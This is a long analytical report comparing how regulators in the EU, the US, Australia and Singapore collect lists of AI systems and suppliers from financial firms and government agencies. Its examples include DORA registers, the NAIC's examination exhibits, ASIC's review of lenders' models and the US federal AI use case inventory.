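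Firms can add their own information to the register, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, so a bank could mark which services contain AI. The marks would help the bank, but supervisors could add them up across banks only if every bank used the same definition.

### How supervisors choose critical suppliers

The registers contain much more information about suppliers than about AI. The three EU authorities use them to find suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, and can then oversee those suppliers directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities start by combining register data across firms and countries.

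DORA sets four criteria for designation. The authorities must consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. For the first criterion, they consider both the number of firms that use the supplier and the total value of those firms' assets. Using both measures means that a supplier to a thousand small insurers and a supplier to three giant banks can both attract attention.

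On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. The list included cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Each supplier has a lead overseer that can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. Suppliers can face financial penalties in some circumstances.

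No company that mainly develops AI models was on the list, and none is on the UK's list of critical suppliers. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme. The officials gave no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports only that the law could "eventually" reach these companies.

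The developers may be missing from the 2025 list because few firms used language models for critical functions when they filled in the registers behind it, which would fit EIOPA's finding that most insurers were still running trials. Or many firms may have depended on a developer through a cloud contract that did not bring the developer's name into the register. The list alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the second is the main reason, developers could become critical to European finance some time before the registers show it.

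### Burden, completeness and detail

The survey was much less work for firms than the register. An insurer had two months to fill in one questionnaire about one technology. Firms must maintain the register permanently, and a large bank may need thousands of rows. In their *Final Report On Draft Implementing Technical Standards on the standard templates* (2024), the three authorities tried to limit this work by cutting some fields after consulting the industry and requiring others only for critical or important functions.

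The register still proved hard to fill in. Jimber's *DORA register of information* puts the number of errors in a trial run at about 235,000 across more than 1,000 institutions, or up to 235 each on average. Jimber sells security software to firms that must keep the register, so it has an interest in making the task look difficult. But the most common faults it lists (missing fields, wrong identifiers and incomplete contract data) would matter for designation. If fifty banks enter the same supplier under different identifiers, the supplier will look smaller than it is. Automatic checks can catch badly formed identifiers but not contracts that a bank forgot to enter.

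The register is still more complete for bought technology, because firms must keep it and supervisors know which firms should have sent one. Neither was true of EIOPA's survey, but it could include systems that insurers had built themselves or based on free models. It also asked about things that matter for judging AI, such as whether a system was still on trial and how autonomous it was. The EU has a separate database for individual high-risk AI systems under its AI Act.

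The survey and the register would be more useful together. An insurer that reports a purchased chatbot in the survey should have a matching contract in its register, and a supervisor with both records could ask about any mismatch. That would require supervisors to use each insurer's survey answers individually, but EIOPA had said it would use them in aggregate. Insurers might also answer less frankly if they expected this check.

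In November 2026 the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Firms with a well-kept DORA register have already mapped most of their dependence on cloud suppliers. To map their dependence on AI, they would have to ask their suppliers which models run inside the services they have bought, and the register's standard templates have no field for recording this.

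## US insurance regulators: from surveys to examinations

States regulate most insurance in the United States. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, writes model rules and examination handbooks but cannot make insurers answer questions. For its AI surveys, groups of states sent out the questionnaires under their authority to conduct market conduct examinations, which are inspections of how insurers treat customers, so insurers that received one had to reply. Refusals to answer should therefore affect the NAIC's results much less than the UK's or EIOPA's.

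The NAIC surveyed one line of insurance at a time.

| Line (year of results) | States involved | Insurers that answered | Published rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto (2022) | 9 | 193 | 88% | Using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it |
| Home (2023) | 10 | 194 | 70% | The same |
| Life (2023) | 14 | 161 | 58% | The same |
| Health (2025) | 16 | 93 | 84% | Already using AI |

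The last column matters because the 88% for auto insurers includes those that only intended to look into AI some day, as well as those that had automated their claims. Auto insurers may therefore not lead health insurers in AI use. If one in ten of the 169 auto insurers counted in the 88% were only planning or exploring, 79% were using AI, which is less than the health figure. The auto insurers also answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the health insurers answered after it.

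The states mostly questioned large companies. Auto insurers had to answer if they wrote more than $75 million in premiums in 2020, and the threshold for home insurers was $50 million. Life insurers were included if they had more than $250 million in premiums on individual policies in 2021 or term policies on more than 10,000 lives, and the states added some technology start-ups. The states could compel answers only from the insurers they asked, so these rates are weak evidence about small insurers.

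Nearly a third of health insurers said they did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination, or about 30 companies if the share refers to all 93. A health insurer may use a model to help decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, and a model that learned from past approvals could unintentionally turn down one group of patients more often. The survey does not show whether this happened. The true share of insurers without regular testing may well be higher than a third, because companies were describing their own diligence to their regulators and could interpret "regularly" loosely.

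### The four exhibits

The NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group wanted a tool that a state could use on a single insurer and reuse the next year. It introduced a draft AI Systems Evaluation Tool in July 2025, according to *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick. States don't have to use the tool, Fenwick notes, but insurers are subject to examination where a regulator chooses to apply it. By August 2026 the group had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The supplement adds questions to the examinations that states already carry out.

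At the end of August, the NAIC (2026) presented version 5.0, which consists of four questionnaires called exhibits. Regulators may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer makes little use of AI or uses it only for low-risk work.

Exhibit A is a grid with 13 rows for business areas such as marketing, claims and reinsurance. In each row, the insurer enters the number of AI systems in use and the number added over a period the regulator chooses. It then counts models, the components that learn from data and produce an output, with one count for those that directly affect consumers and another for those that materially affect the insurer's finances. Both counts are split into generalized linear models (GLMs, a long-established statistical technique), generative or agentic models, and all others. A final column lists use cases. A single claims tool could correctly appear in its row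 as one system, three models and two use cases.

Version 5.0 also has an explicit request for a model inventory, which earlier versions only implied. Each entry should give the model's purpose, wider use case, business area, effects on consumers and finances, and inherent risk (the risk before any controls). This inventory would be much like the lists that US banks have kept since 2011. An insurer that already has an inventory of its AI systems may offer it in place of Exhibit A.

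In Exhibit B, the insurer describes its controls on AI, either in prose or through a checklist. Regulators ask who is responsible, what the board does, how the company tests vendors' systems, and whether a person is involved in decisions about consumers. They also ask whether staff cuts accompanied a new system. The checklist has 16 points on the insurer's processes, and the insurer cites a document and page number for each. These citations are a small but useful change from the pilot version, because an examiner can check the document.

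Exhibit C covers high-risk models one at a time. Its 15 items include the model's version, developer and last test date, whether the insurer can modify it, and whether any regulator has acted against the company over it. The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", so a lenient rating could keep a model out of Exhibit C. Examiners can guard against this by asking for the risk assessment and the inventory first.

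Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including aerial photographs, criminal convictions, facial analysis, social media and race, and leaves a row for others the regulator may specify. For each type its models use, the insurer explains how they use it and either says the data came from inside the company or names the vendor that supplied it.

### One insurer, from request to follow-up

Suppose an auto insurer in Wisconsin receives a request from the regulator that is limited to claims, covers the past 12 months and sets a materiality threshold of $5 million. The insurer's claims department has three AI systems: a photo estimator that works out repair costs and suggests a settlement to the adjuster, a summariser that condenses long claim files, and a tool that assigns claims to adjusters. Only the summariser is new.

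The insurer enters three systems, one of them recent. It counts only the photo estimator under direct consumer impact, because the NAIC limits that category to AI that makes a decision or suggests one. The summariser only "supports" the adjuster, so the insurer enters zero in the column for generative models with consumer impact, even though a language model has condensed every long claim file. If a summary leaves out a doctor's note, the adjuster may pay too little. The count doesn't show this risk, so an examiner would have to notice the summariser in the use-case column or the inventory.

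Financial impact is harder to fill in. The NAIC defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's finances would change, but it is unclear which figure the insurer should compare with that amount. If the photo estimator handles $200 million of claims a year, it is far over the threshold when the insurer uses the total value of those claims, but falls below it when the insurer uses a plausible error of 2%, or $4 million.

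The examiner sees that a model is suggesting settlements and sends the other exhibits. For Exhibit B, the insurer cites a page of its policy that requires an adjuster to review every estimate. The insurer has rated the photo estimator a moderate risk, but the examiner has seen the model in the inventory and asks for the details in Exhibit C anyway. The answers show that a vendor owns the model, that the insurer can't modify it, and that it was last tested before the vendor's latest update. Exhibit D shows that the model also uses postcodes.

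Up to this point the examiner has only the insurer's own account, but can now ask for specific evidence, such as 100 claim files in which the photo estimator suggested an amount. If adjusters changed the amount in only two of them, either the model is very good or the adjusters are approving its figures without checking them. Comparing the settlements with actual repair costs would help show which.

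That follow-up provides most of the value. According to the NAIC, the answers should affect how an examiner plans an examination and how far any further work goes. *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, legal advice from Mondaq, likewise treats a pilot request as an early, examination-style inquiry that may influence where examiners look.

In August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave the working group a reason to press insurers for documents. When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic hears most of this in conversation and had not seen much documentation to support it. Imsirovic suggested that an insurer should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

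The grid is weakest on AI agents. It counts generative and agentic models in the same column, so a model that drafts letters and an agent that pays claims add the same amount to the total. Exhibit C distinguishes models that automate decisions from those that only advise, and in the prose version of Exhibit B regulators ask how the insurer assesses autonomy and whether actions can be reversed. An examiner who stops after Exhibit A won't have this information. The omission may not matter much yet, since Imsirovic described agents at insurers as mostly in early pilots, but it could soon matter more. Imsirovic cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers through which agents can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

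### The pilot

Ten states were to test the tool from January 2026, according to the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). Minutes of the NAIC committee that oversees the working group show that the pilot began in March, when more states were joining. California and Louisiana brought the total to 12, joining Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) reports that the states mostly approached insurers based within their own borders.

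The number of insurers is less clear. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that ten companies would take part, but ten is also the number of states in the NAIC's plan.

Some states added the exhibits to a planned examination, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions. This flexibility suits an examiner, who needs to know about one company, but it rules out a national count. If one state set a threshold of $5 million and another let insurers choose their own, identical companies would report different numbers. The surveys had faults, but every insurer in a given line of insurance received the same questions.

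The working group planned to run the pilot through September, although it did not expect every state to finish by then. Feedback midway through the pilot was about tightening the language on materiality and clarifying Exhibit A, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026) in July. Version 5.0 addressed both, but it also made Exhibit A longer. The draft from before the pilot had 15 business areas with four counts each, or 60 possible numbers. Version 5.0 has 13 areas with eight counts each, or 104. Many of those will be blank or zero for any one insurer (an auto insurer doesn't authorise medical treatment, for example), and a regulator can cut rows, but an insurer that uses AI throughout its business has more numbers to work out than before.

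Version 5.0 added an explanation of machine learning, a plain statement that GLMs can cause unfair discrimination, and separate columns for counting them. Those columns also make it easier for a regulator to set the GLMs aside. On 17 September, the legal news service Law360 reported the changes under the headline *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. "Expands" is a little strong, because the earlier draft already covered any machine-based system that produces predictions or recommendations, which includes most machine learning.

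The group scheduled 30 days of public comment on version 5.0 and 14 days on version 6.0. It planned to consider adopting version 7.0 at the Fall National Meeting, in a session that the NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists for 16 November. It is unclear whether the group adopted the supplement there.

### Burden, overlap and confidentiality

Hilton reports that trade groups criticised the project heavily from the start. The most detailed objections come from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose 275 members hold 93% of the life insurance industry's assets. The NAIC published the ACLI's letter of 21 July 2026 with version 5.0, so readers can compare what the industry wanted in July with what it got a few weeks later.

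| ACLI's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Leave out GLMs and similar transparent models | Still included, in their own columns |
| Remove legal and compliance work; remove or narrow services to insurance agents | Neither area remains in Exhibit A |
| Limit "other" uses to those that could affect consumers or finances | Adopted in almost the same words |
| Define "currently in use" as used within the past 12 months | Not adopted |
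| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Kept, with one column fewer |
| Let an insurer send several states the same answers | Regulators "may accept" earlier answers that are still current |
| State the confidentiality protections | Answers to stay confidential under the requesting state's authority |

One of these arguments is over GLMs, which estimate how several factors relate to an outcome, using an equation whose general form a person has chosen. In the multiplicative version, an insurer might start from an expected yearly cost of $800, multiply by 1.5 for a driver under 25 and by 1.1 for a certain district, and get $1,320, with factors that anyone can read. ACLI argued that such models are well understood, that existing oversight already covers them, and that including them would add a lot of reporting for little benefit. It cited EIOPA, which had concluded that the risks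 of these models come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from their structure.

EIOPA's conclusion supports the regulators' case at least as much as ACLI's. If the danger comes from how a company chooses and uses its factors, a questionnaire largely about governance is a sensible way to ask about it. The 1.1 factor for the district is transparent, but it would still be a problem if the district were standing in for race. ACLI has a stronger argument about duplication, because a state that has already reviewed an insurer's pricing formula may learn little from seeing it again.

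Insurers also worry about duplication between states. Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade group, raised the prospect of repetitive requests from different states at a working group meeting in February, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Regulators responded with coordination calls and the provision on earlier answers. That provision leaves the choice with the regulator. It also works badly when states customise their requests, since an answer prepared for Iowa's threshold and questions may not fit Vermont's.

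Regulators defended the breadth of the pilot as temporary. According to the February minutes, they wanted to collect as much as possible and narrow the questions afterwards. They also added wording to say that questions about an insurer's governance create no new requirements. That is legally correct, but an insurer that has to report having no written AI programme will probably write one.

Insurers have a real concern about confidentiality, since their answers could reveal how they price policies or catch fraud. The promise of confidentiality in version 5.0 depends on the law of the requesting state, and the NAIC tells regulators to cite the statutes that apply. An insurer that receives a separate questionnaire outside an examination has good reason to ask which statute applies.

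Secrecy also hinders regulators. Exhibits C and D would give a state the names of an insurer's AI and data vendors. The pilot states met almost weekly to discuss their experiences, but they would have to combine those names to spot a vendor shared by insurers in several states. Confidentiality rules that differ by state make that harder.

### California's own survey

States that joined the pilot could still take other action on AI, and California soon did. In November 2026 its insurance department announced a Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey. Insurers are to describe how they deploy and oversee AI, what part outside vendors play, and how AI has affected their operations, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department plans to use the answers to decide whether consumers need further safeguards or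 insurers need more guidance.

It is unclear whether insurers have to reply. The department is "seeking information" and has set a deadline of 30 December, which would fit either a voluntary or a compulsory survey. If it is voluntary, the department may base its decisions about safeguards on answers from the more careful companies.

The department has also invited consumers, researchers, technology developers and insurers to an online workshop on 15 December to discuss transparency, fairness, privacy, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology. The workshop comes 15 days before the survey deadline, so participants will have to discuss safeguards without the survey's results.

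## Australia and Singapore: reviewing the lists that firms keep

The NAIC's tool is a regulator's form for insurers to fill in, but regulators in Australia and Singapore have paid more attention to the lists that firms keep, or ought to keep, for themselves. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial firms and polices how they treat customers, asked 23 licensees for details of their AI and compared the answers with the firms' own policies. It published its findings in REP 798, *Beware the gap* (October 2024).

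### How ASIC chose firms and use cases

ASIC picked the firms it thought most likely to use AI, based on their business models and its own intelligence. The firms came from banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, and all but two had at least one AI use case that affected consumers. Selecting firms this way works well for looking for problems, but it doesn't give a good measure of adoption. ASIC cautioned that its sample did not represent AI use generally, or even the sectors in the review.

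The firms reported 624 use cases that were live or in development in December 2023. ASIC defined AI broadly because even a technique that a firm has used for years can harm consumers if the firm governs it badly. But ASIC left out back-office work, trading and other uses that didn't affect consumers directly or indirectly.

ASIC asked when each model went into use, what technique it used and whether a third party had developed it. It also asked what risks the firm had identified, how the firm reduced them, how it monitored the model and whether a human was "in the loop". The firms also handed over their AI strategies, policies and procedures, and ASIC met 12 of the firms in June 2024 to ask for more context.

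The total of 624 is probably too low, because some of the larger firms put several use cases on one line of their answer, and ASIC counted each line as one unless the firm confirmed a different number. Three firms reported more than 100 use cases each, which together make up at least 303 of the 624, or nearly half. ASIC read the details of every use case at firms with few, but only a selection at firms with many.

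### What the firms reported in December 2023

The figures are three years old and mostly of historical interest. ASIC found that 57% of all use cases were less than two years old or still in development, and took this as a sign that adoption was accelerating rapidly. The percentage is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because a list of current systems omits those that firms have retired. Suppose a bank launches ten models every year, retires each after four years and always has ten more in development. Its list will always have 50 entries, 30 of them (60%) less than two years old or in development, even though its use of AI isn't growing.

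ASIC's counts by year are more persuasive. Among the use cases with a known technique and date, firms launched 42 in 2021, 86 in 2022 and 136 in 2023. Retirements could explain the whole rise only if firms had dropped more than two-thirds of their 2021 models within two years. That seems unlikely because some models on the lists dated from 2000, so launches probably did accelerate.

Generative AI made up 5% of the use cases in operation but 22% of those in development. In the 2026 UK survey it made up 56% of systems, though that survey also covered the back-office tools that ASIC left out.

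Third parties had developed the models in 30% of use cases, but at 13 of the 23 firms they had developed at least half the models, and at four firms all of them. The overall share was low because firms with long lists tended to build more of their models themselves. A regulator with only the 30% figure would have underestimated how many firms depended on vendors.

Eleven firms, or 48%, had no AI policy that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as bias. Thirteen had no documented rule or principle about telling consumers when AI was involved. No firm appeared to have a specific way for consumers to contest what an AI system had done.

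### Comparing each firm's AI with its controls

Totals like these don't show whether the firms with weak policies were also the ones that used AI heavily. If half of all firms have updated their policies for AI, they could be the half that uses AI most or the half that uses it least. To find out, a regulator has to compare each firm's AI use with its controls. ASIC judged how mature each firm's AI governance was, from firms that had not considered AI risks to those with a central strategy and a committee in charge. It then compared that maturity with the nature and scale of the firm's AI use.

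| AI use | Maturity of AI governance | Firms | ASIC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | High | 8 | Broadly aligned, but possibly coming under pressure |
| Low | Low | 9 | Broadly aligned, with no significant risk yet |
| Low | High | 4 | Governance ahead of use |
| Significant | Low | 2 | Use ahead of governance, the greatest source of risk |

The two firms in the last row were relatively small, and neither used or was developing generative AI. A questionnaire limited to generative AI, like EIOPA's, would have revealed no problems at either. The eight firms in the first row had 41 of the 48 generative AI use cases and some of the best controls in the sample. A regulator that expected the weakest controls where the technology was newest would have been misled.

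ASIC described one firm whose use of AI had grown faster than its controls. The firm listed ten use cases and had not rated the risk of any of them. One was a model that predicted whether a borrower would default, and its score could contribute to a refusal of credit. About ten months after the launch, an internal report to a senior committee called the model a "black box" and said that staff had built it with "limited understanding" of the vendor's platform, but on a list it would have looked like any other credit model. The firm kept using the model for several months after the report before replacing it with a simpler one.

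ASIC learned from the list that the model existed, but needed the internal report to see what was wrong with it. The same was true of two other lenders, which both used models to predict default and could have given identical answers about the models' purpose. At one, the vendor recalibrated the scores, and the lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". At the other, weekly monitoring caught some unexpected scores, and staff traced the cause and checked whether any customer had suffered.

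Reading individual entries also showed that a firm's policy might not cover the systems it already had. One firm required staff to consider whether to tell consumers about AI, so a survey would have counted it as having such a policy. ASIC asked how the firm had applied the policy to one model that affected insurance claims. The firm had not applied it, because the model was older than the policy. "It wasn't in our process then; it is now," the firm said.

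ASIC's request for a list also tested whether firms kept one. Some firms needed extra time to collect their use cases, and ASIC suspected that they had no AI inventory or had recorded their models across several registers. Another firm's policy required it to enter every model in a central register, but while preparing its answer to ASIC, the firm found that some were missing. Overseers who ask firms for a total should expect similar omissions, though they are less likely to hear about them.

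### What close reading costs

ASIC reviewed 23 of Australia's thousands of licensed firms. The firms' lists dated from December 2023, ten months before the report, and many of the systems in development could have gone live in that time. A firm whose controls were adequate in December could have been misclassified in the table by the time the report came out in October 2024.

ASIC published totals and anonymous case studies, but no list of use cases. Borrowers scored by the "black box" model could not tell from the report that the case study described their lender, and outside researchers could not check how ASIC had sorted the firms. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since firms would probably write less frank internal reports if they expected publication.

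ASIC also did not test how individual models affected consumers, so it could say that a firm had failed to consider bias, but not whether the firm's model was biased. ASIC would have needed data on the decisions themselves and much more time with each firm to establish that.

### What Australian regulators did next

When ASIC published the review, it undertook to keep monitoring how licensees used AI. Its later open letter to industry, which the law firm Sparke Helmore dates to 8 May 2026, addressed a newer danger, the cyber threat from new AI models. According to Corrs, another law firm, ASIC told businesses not to "wait for perfect clarity" before dealing with that threat. ASIC cited its case against FIIG Securities to reinforce the message that cyber defences must be demonstrably effective and proportionate to the business. A firm without a good inventory will find it harder to meet that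 standard.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, did its own review of selected large firms in late 2025. In April, APRA (2026) wrote to every firm it regulates that all the firms it had reviewed were adopting AI, but few had put governance of it into practice. It now expects, among other things, "an inventory of AI tooling and AI use cases". The US banking agencies have not set this expectation.

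Listing both tools and use cases is sensible because either list alone can hide a bank's dependence on one vendor. A list of use cases may show a claims sorter, a code assistant and a customer chatbot as separate systems, although all three stop working when one vendor's model fails. A list of tools may include that vendor without showing that the bank uses its model for all three jobs. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses, and that few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. An inventory would show this dependence only if it linked each use case to its tool, which the letter does not explicitly ask for.

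APRA also found two kinds of AI that an inventory can easily miss. Staff were using AI tools outside the approved controls, and many firms relied on policies or after-the-fact checks instead of technical blocks. Vendors were also increasingly building AI into ordinary software, which can make it hard for a firm to see which model it depends on. APRA expects firms to map the whole supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers, but they will struggle to do that if vendors won't cooperate. One firm in ASIC's review could not name the technique behind some of its models because vendors, citing intellectual property, rarely offered more than marketing material.

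APRA said when it released the letter that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", so the inventory is an expectation under existing rules. But APRA warned that it would take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. A large bank that couldn't produce a list of its AI would have trouble arguing that it was managing those risks.

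The letter doesn't include the number of firms APRA reviewed or the number of AI systems they had. A bank can use it to learn what its supervisor expects, but unlike ASIC's counts by year, it can't serve as a baseline for measuring change.

### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, also began by reviewing a few firms. In 2024 it examined how major banks managed the risks of their AI models, and that December it published its observations in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. The paper treats identifying AI, keeping an inventory of it and rating its materiality as three separate processes, though a bank can't list AI that it hasn't identified or rate AI that it hasn't listed.

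In November 2025 MAS proposed to extend such expectations from the large banks to all financial institutions. According to VietnamPlus' *Singapore proposed guidelines to manage AI risks in financial sector*, firms would, under the draft, set up clear processes to identify AI across the organisation, keep accurate and up-to-date inventories, and rate the materiality of their AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Impact broadly means how much harm an error could do, and reliance means how far the firm acts on the output without a person checking it. To rate a system this way, a bank would need to record at least what the system does, what kind of model it uses and what staff do with its output.

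The draft made each firm responsible for keeping its inventory current. This can be difficult because a system's rating can change even when its software doesn't. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications, and officers read each application as well. The bank rates its reliance on the model as low. A year later, the officers are busy and read only the summaries. Reliance is now high, but the technology department has changed nothing and has no reason to update the entry. Only the lending department could report the change, so a bank that leaves its inventory entirely to technical staff will probably end up with outdated ratings.

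The industry's main worry was that the draft was too broad. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, objected that the draft could require full AI governance for low-impact internal tools, such as anomaly detection. Fully validating every minor tool would waste effort, but a bank has to list a tool and consider its use before it can know the tool's impact is low. An anomaly detector that helps internal auditors choose which invoices to read may matter little, while similar software that freezes customers' accounts on suspicion of fraud can leave people without money for rent. A short entry for every tool, with heavier controls only for those rated material, would meet most of ASIFMA's objection without leaving gaps in the list.

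The draft already allowed for some differences between firms. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) explains that firms that had built AI into their business would apply the full measures, while others would need only basic policies. Branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms could use their parent's framework. That saves work, but if the parent also keeps the inventory, MAS will need that inventory to show which systems affect customers in Singapore.

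MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). Firms can phase them in. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025).

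The 2024 paper grouped inventories with risk management systems. If MAS kept that grouping, firms will need their inventories by October 2027, a year before the controls on developing and running AI take effect. That order makes sense because a bank that knows which of its systems are material can fix those first. Supervisors would also have a year in which they could ask for lists that firms had already compiled and look for firms whose AI use has grown faster than their controls, as ASIC did.

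In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit to help firms with this work, which it had developed with a consortium of 24 members, including banks and insurers. According to the law firm Linklaters, the toolkit's handbook covers 17 considerations, including the ability to keep an AI inventory.

The final guidelines also make firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide as part of their services (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). This gives a bank reason to insist that a vendor disclose which models its product contains before the bank signs a contract. AI agents may be harder to list and rate, because a firm can give an agent more authority without replacing the model. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs on agents, so firms may have to rate their agents before that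 guidance exists.

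## The US government's inventory of its own AI use

Regulators in Australia and Singapore expect firms to keep lists of their AI use, but those lists stay inside the firms. The US government publishes the inventory of its own AI use entry by entry, so outsiders can compare an agency's list with the previous year's or with another agency's. Auditors, journalists and researchers have made these comparisons and found many faults.

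### The legal basis

In December 2020, President Donald Trump's *Executive Order 13960* directed agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, excluding classified and sensitive ones. Agencies were slow to act. By the summer of 2022, according to the privacy group EPIC, some had complied with parts of the order.

Congress made the inventory a legal requirement that December in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act, which appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, has the director of OMB require an inventory from every agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The requirement lasts five years, so it should lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. If it lapses, the inventory would depend on executive orders and memoranda, which a president can withdraw without Congress.

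President Biden's 2023 executive order and a 2024 OMB memorandum added safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. OMB kept the yearly inventory and many of the safeguards but merged the two labels into one, "high-impact".

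The duty has also remained in place since the government switched to the term "super intelligence", as the title of the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* shows.

### One tool under the 2025 instructions

An agency that pays disability benefits might buy a language model that condenses each applicant's medical records into one page, which an examiner reads before deciding the claim.

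The agency first checks whether it can leave the tool out. OMB excludes AI in national security systems and AI used for basic or applied research, but neither exclusion covers the summariser. If the agency's scientists had only been studying how well language models read medical notes, they could have left the project out. But they would have had to list it if they were building a tool for the agency, if the project already influenced decisions about people, or if the agency had approved its move into operations.

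A list of 20 common commercial uses comes next. It includes drafting documents, generating code, sorting email and unlocking phones by face recognition. An agency can report each use once, however many offices rely on it. One of the 20 is summarising the key points of a lengthy report, which is roughly what the tool does, but the agency may not report the tool there if its use is high-impact. The high-impact label therefore affects whether the public sees a separate entry for the tool, as well as which safeguards apply.

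Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things like rights, safety or access to government services. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes are high-impact, including decisions about benefits. AI can still be high-impact when an examiner makes the final decision. But the agency can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by arguing that examiners rely on the records and use the AI summary only to navigate them.

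If the agency accepts the label, it writes an individual entry and lists the tool's stage as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The standard form has 23 fields, though not every use needs all of them. The fields include the problem the tool is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, its data and any demographic variables it uses. Deployed high-impact uses have nine more fields, covering testing, impact assessment, likely effects, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and public feedback.

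Agencies do not have to give those nine answers for a pilot. A pilot is also exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. An agency that calls a working tool a pilot therefore faces fewer requirements and can disclose less about the tool.

Finally, the agency decides what to publish. It can withhold a use if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but if only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB does not let agencies withhold information to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that rebuilt the register from OMB's data, counts 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA. The actual number could be higher, because an agency may remove a use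 from its public list altogether.

### What the 2025 total includes

The 2025 inventory, which OMB released in April 2026, lists 3,611 individual use cases, 445 of which agencies labelled high-impact. AI Analytics counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses in pre-deployment and 314 that agencies had retired. The other 338 entries are not assigned to any of these stages. Only the deployed uses, 29% of entries, definitely described AI in regular operation.

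The total is also a poor guide to the AI that most federal employees use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that over three-quarters of the largest agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may appear only on an agency's separate list of common uses, while a model that helps three astronomers sort images can be a full entry. Some agencies publish more detail about common uses. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes estimated licence counts for each category, which give a rough idea of scale.

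Agencies also differ in what they count as AI. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings reports in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally several times, while others did not. Descriptions can also be too short to be useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an FBI tool whose output the Justice Department described only as "text".

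### How fast the inventory grew

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings put it at 69%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different 2024 totals.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Against the later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
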